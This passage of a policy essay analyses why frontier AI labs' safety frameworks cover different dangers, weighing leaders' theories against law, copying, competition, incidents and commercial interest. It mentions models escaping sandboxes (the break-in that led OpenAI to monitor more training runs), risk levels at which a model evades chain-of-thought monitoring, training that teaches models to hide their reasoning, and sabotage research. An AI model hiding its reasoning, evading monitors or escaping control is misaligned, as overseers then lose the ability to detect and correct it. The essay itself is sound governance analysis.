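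Even so, OpenAI endorsed only one of two principles that the Future of Life Institute asked companies about. It agreed that developers should be careful about training that could teach models to hide their reasoning, but it didn't endorse making models reason in ways people can understand. Zhipu endorsed both. OpenAI's answers fit a company that wants to read its models' reasoning for as long as it can but won't promise to keep it readable.

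Interpretability research also varies more than the frameworks do. While Amodei set a 2027 deadline for reliable tools, in December 2025 Google DeepMind's team gave up its goal of reverse-engineering whole networks and turned to partial methods that are useful sooner. The team cited rapid progress in AI and interpretability's record of successes and failures. Both decisions suit people who expect general AI soon, but they lead to different research. Google DeepMind's researchers appear to have made the choice themselves, so the difference isn't good evidence of Hassabis's influence.

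xAI is the main exception. Its leader's theory appeared most clearly in a formal rule, the honesty test, while the institute's count contains no safety papers from the company at all. A small safety staff can add a benchmark to a framework in a few weeks, whereas a research programme needs people and years of work. The rule was also easy to remove.

Google DeepMind's research and policy are closer to each other than to Hassabis's theory, and neither focuses much on learning after release. The priorities of the lab's research fund for outside scientists include oversight, dangerous abilities, alignment, interpretability and safety guarantees, but not continual learning. The lab's research covers more dangers than its framework does, but one of the additions, robot safety, doesn't seem to come from Hassabis's theory.

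## Other explanations: law, imitation, incidents and money

Three labs made manipulation a safety priority without any change in their leaders' theories, so something else must have caused the shift. It may also explain some of the priorities that seem to follow from a theory.

### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits catastrophic risk to three kinds of event: a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

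New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and requires an identical framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect in January 2027.

The EU code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of the same four types, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signing is attractive to companies because regulators then presume they comply with the Act. The code also reaches beyond Europe. Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman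 saying Anthropic had to assess risks even from services it might not offer in Europe.

If law drives safety priorities, labs should add new categories to their documents after the rules appear, in words similar to the rules, and mainly at the companies the rules cover. We would have no reason to expect these patterns if priorities came only from leaders' theories of the path to general AI.

### How manipulation came back at OpenAI

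OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. By then, the draft EU code had also made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The final code, published that July, required signatories to assess manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI brought the category back in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet SB 53 and the EU code. SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation, so the category almost certainly came from the EU code.

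The wording supports the same conclusion. OpenAI defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", a phrase that also appears, with British spelling, in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes both people being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, as in the code, and the crimes listed in SB 53: murder, assault, extortion and theft.

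But OpenAI hasn't changed its mind about the danger. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, sets no levels for manipulation, and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) also says that the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't track manipulation, remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic, by comparison, published its legal framework before it had to cover manipulation. It released the first version, written for SB 53, on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to publish such a plan. That version left out manipulation, but by July 2026 Anthropic listed it among the risks the framework covered.

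Meta refused to sign the European code, and it is the only one of the five labs compared earlier that doesn't mention manipulation in its framework. Five labs are too few to prove that the code made the difference, and Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but this is the pattern we would expect if law shaped the labs' frameworks.

### What the labs add and leave out

In the table, "for study" means that OpenAI promises research on a danger but sets no threshold.

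| Danger | SB 53 and RAISE | EU code | OpenAI's own framework | OpenAI's legal framework | Anthropic's own policy | Anthropic's legal framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | For study | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | If largely unsupervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | Yes | By agents only, for study | Yes, without levels | No | Yes |
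| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | For study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | No | Within loss of control | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes | Not a separate category |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's legal frameworks both cover every danger named in the rules, but each company's own policy leaves some out. Anthropic, for example, removed nuclear weapons from its own policy in February 2026 but covers them in its legal framework. OpenAI also includes them in its legal framework, even though it says nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

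Automated research shows the opposite pattern. Both companies give it a threshold in their own policies, though neither American law mentions it.

The effect of law is harder to separate from the effect of a leader's theory when both would lead a lab to do the same safety work. California's SB 53 requires large developers to manage the risks of models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and a leader who believes in scaling should worry about that risk anyway. Anthropic published its pilot report on sabotage in October 2025, a month after SB 53 became law but nine months after the bill was introduced. Anthropic probably began the research before the law passed, but it could already have been taking the bill into account.

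The revenue condition in SB 53 also helps to explain why SSI, AMI Labs and Ineffable have no frameworks. A company without substantial sales doesn't have to publish one, whatever its founder believes. It could still publish one voluntarily, as Anthropic did two years before California passed the law. The legislature noted in SB 53 that major developers were already publishing frameworks, so the labs' existing practice influenced the law.

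The European code comes closer than most labs' own policies to dealing with models that change after release. In METR's template, a developer reassesses its most capable models every six months, but can skip this if a model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and conditions of use haven't changed. OpenAI also checks every six months whether its reports need updating, but its exception mentions only capabilities, so the exception could apply even if a model's values had drifted. The company's own framework has the same gap. However, OpenAI separately promises an update if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

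### How the threshold policy spread

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to try it, that September. Anthropic wanted its rivals to do the same, and called this a "race to the top". According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI still credits METR's proposal in its 2026 legal framework.

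The definitions of catastrophe suggest copying too. Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. OpenAI uses the same two figures in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, but its legal framework uses the much lower ones from SB 53. Although the two companies could have chosen the larger figures independently, since they are round numbers, they could not plausibly have arrived at the same overall design, with thresholds matched to safeguards, without knowing of each other's work.

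Copying can also spread omissions. The first threshold policy came from Anthropic, whose leader, Dario Amodei, thinks general AI may not need to learn after release. The policy assumed that staff could test a finished model. Labs that borrowed the design would have borrowed that assumption, including Google DeepMind, whose leader disagrees with Amodei about continual learning. If so, Amodei's theory influenced other labs' policies more than some of their own leaders' theories did. A simpler explanation is that the companies may have written policies for the models they had in 2023, which Anthropic points out were essentially chat programs.

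Copying doesn't explain why some labs ignored the common framework design. DeepSeek, for example, could have adapted a published framework in a few weeks but didn't. Copying also doesn't explain why OpenAI put so much research into keeping models' reasoning readable, which was not part of that design.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Competition seems to have more effect on how much labs promise than on which dangers they cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Version 3 replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic would do alone and a stricter list of what it thought the whole industry should do.

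Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) presents this as a collective action problem. Suppose a careful lab creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careless lab a 4% chance. If the careful lab stops and nothing else changes, the combined risk falls from about 5% to 4%. But if its customers and researchers move to the careless lab and speed it up, that lab's risk might rise to 6%, which is higher than the combined risk before the pause. The argument depends on how much the rival's risk would rise, which nobody knows.

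Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial could provide better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic also expected to need some safeguards later that no company could put in place alone. RAND, for example, considers the highest level of security it defines impossible at present and thinks it would probably require government help.

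Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it. GovAI summarises one argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky also thinks that risk reports will be more honest if their conclusions can't automatically block a release. He believes the new version keeps the original aims of pushing the company to build safeguards, trying out practices that governments might adopt, and building agreement about the risks.

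In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people relied on when they made important decisions. He objects that a model no longer has to pass any test before its release, and that Anthropic judges whether its own safety arguments are strong enough. In the policy, Anthropic says what it will do if it has a clear lead or if its rivals have strong safeguards, but it makes no specific promise for the situation Mowshowitz thinks most likely, a close rival with weak safeguards.

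The history of the policy partly supports both sides. The promise always had an exception, but in 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, the second version of the policy widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Someone who joined the company because of the 2023 wording therefore has a fair complaint. GovAI largely accepts Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 change but says the company had let people believe the promise was binding.

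Karnofsky is right that a company shouldn't have a strong incentive to misjudge its own models. But Anthropic could have reduced that incentive without dropping the pause, by letting outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI had already responded to competition in a similar way. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its exception, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

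Expecting AI to speed up its own development can make this pressure worse. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, a lab that pauses for three months loses as much progress as it would previously have lost in six. A leader who expects that acceleration therefore has a stronger reason not to pause alone, even though it also gives them more reason to fear the technology.

### What changed after an event

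If incidents drive priorities, changes should come soon after something goes wrong and focus on what failed. OpenAI's decision, within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, to monitor far more of its training runs fits this well. Two months before the break-in, the company had told regulators that it ran models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default. That disclosure did not prevent the escape or lead OpenAI to monitor every run.

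Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks also changed after an event, though this was a discovery rather than an accident. The company announced Mythos Preview's discoveries in April 2026, two months after dropping cyberattacks from its own policy. By June, Anthropic (2026) was proposing a law that would treat offensive cyber operations as one of four catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic cited Mythos's discoveries as evidence that such risks were real.

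Amodei's theory made misuse a central concern throughout this period, so it can't explain why Anthropic gave cyberattacks more prominence in June than in February. Mythos probably explains the change. But the discoveries changed what Anthropic asked of governments more than they changed its own policy, which still had no cyber threshold in July.

Leaders also draw different lessons from the same events. LeCun thought the year's escapes showed that labs needed better sandboxes, whereas Amodei called for the industry to slow down. An incident can determine when a lab acts, but its leader's theory can still influence how it responds.

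### Whether the theories follow the money

A leader who sells access to large models benefits from the belief that larger models will lead to general AI, because it helps justify spending billions on data centres. The founder of a small lab needs a different theory, since investors have little reason to back a company that plans to do the same thing with fewer computers. A leader's business may therefore determine both the theory they adopt and the safety work their lab does.

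Amodei's theory of scaling can't have come from Anthropic's products, because he set it out in 2017, four years before he and several OpenAI colleagues founded the company. The products may still have given him a reason to keep it.

An earlier belief that AI could be dangerous may have shaped both Amodei's theory of scaling and Anthropic itself. In 2016 he co-wrote a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents, so he was already worried about safety before he wrote down the theory. People who held both beliefs then founded Anthropic and hired others who shared them. Anthropic might have put safety first even if Amodei had expected a different route to general AI, although it would probably have studied different dangers. This would help explain why Anthropic and DeepSeek do such different amounts of visible safety work even though their leaders expect nearly the same future.

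The theories also came before the money at two of the new companies. LeCun published his design for world models in 2022, while he worked at Meta, whose main AI products didn't follow it. Silver and Sutton published their essay on learning from experience a year before Ineffable's $1.1 billion became public. Investors seem to have chosen among existing theories rather than created new ones. Their choices can still distort the picture of expert opinion, because researchers who think scaling is enough can stay at a large lab, while those who disagree have more reason to start companies.

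It is harder to tell whether commercial interest explains Sutskever's view. He declared the age of scaling over only after he had left OpenAI and founded SSI. That view suits a lab with less computing power than its rivals, though he may have reached it on scientific grounds. If he became more enthusiastic about scaling as SSI's new computers arrived, commercial interest would look like a better explanation.

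Money can also influence safety priorities directly. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether it was just chasing revenue. But Google also sells AI to a mass audience, and it added manipulation to its framework five months later, so a shared commercial interest can't explain these opposite decisions. Commercial interest better explains why companies joined the European code, since a company that wants European customers benefits from an easier way to comply. When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign, it mentioned both safety and an estimate that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU's economy.

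### What is left for theory to explain

| Explanation | What it explains best | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Manipulation and nuclear weapons in the legal frameworks; no frameworks at companies with little revenue | Policies from before the laws; separate thresholds for automated research |
| Copying | The common design of the frameworks and some of their shared gaps | DeepSeek's lack of a framework; OpenAI's research on readable reasoning |
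| Competition | Weaker promises to pause | Which dangers a lab studies |
| Incidents | The timing of OpenAI's wider monitoring and of Anthropic's proposals on cyberattacks | Preparation for dangers that haven't yet caused harm |
| Commercial interest | Which new theories attract money; why companies join the European code | Opposite decisions on manipulation at OpenAI and Google |
| Earlier beliefs about danger | Different amounts of safety work at labs with similar theories | Why those labs choose particular dangers |

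Anthropic's concern about automated research is the strongest remaining evidence that leaders' theories shape safety priorities. In its June 2026 proposal, Anthropic could choose which dangers the law should cover, and it named biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Compared with its legal framework, this list leaves out manipulation and nuclear weapons and adds automated research, the danger that Amodei's theory makes most urgent. Other labs could have copied the concern from Anthropic, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic had it in the first place.

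Theory also affects how labs measure the dangers that the rules make them assess. CSET explains that companies that sign the European code must define risk levels in advance but choose the levels themselves. OpenAI has three levels for loss of control. At the second, a model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring. At the third, monitoring the model and its reasoning can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control. Regulators required OpenAI to assess loss of control, but OpenAI chose to measure it partly by whether people can still learn what a model is doing from its written reasoning, the safeguard Pachocki had made the company's main bet.
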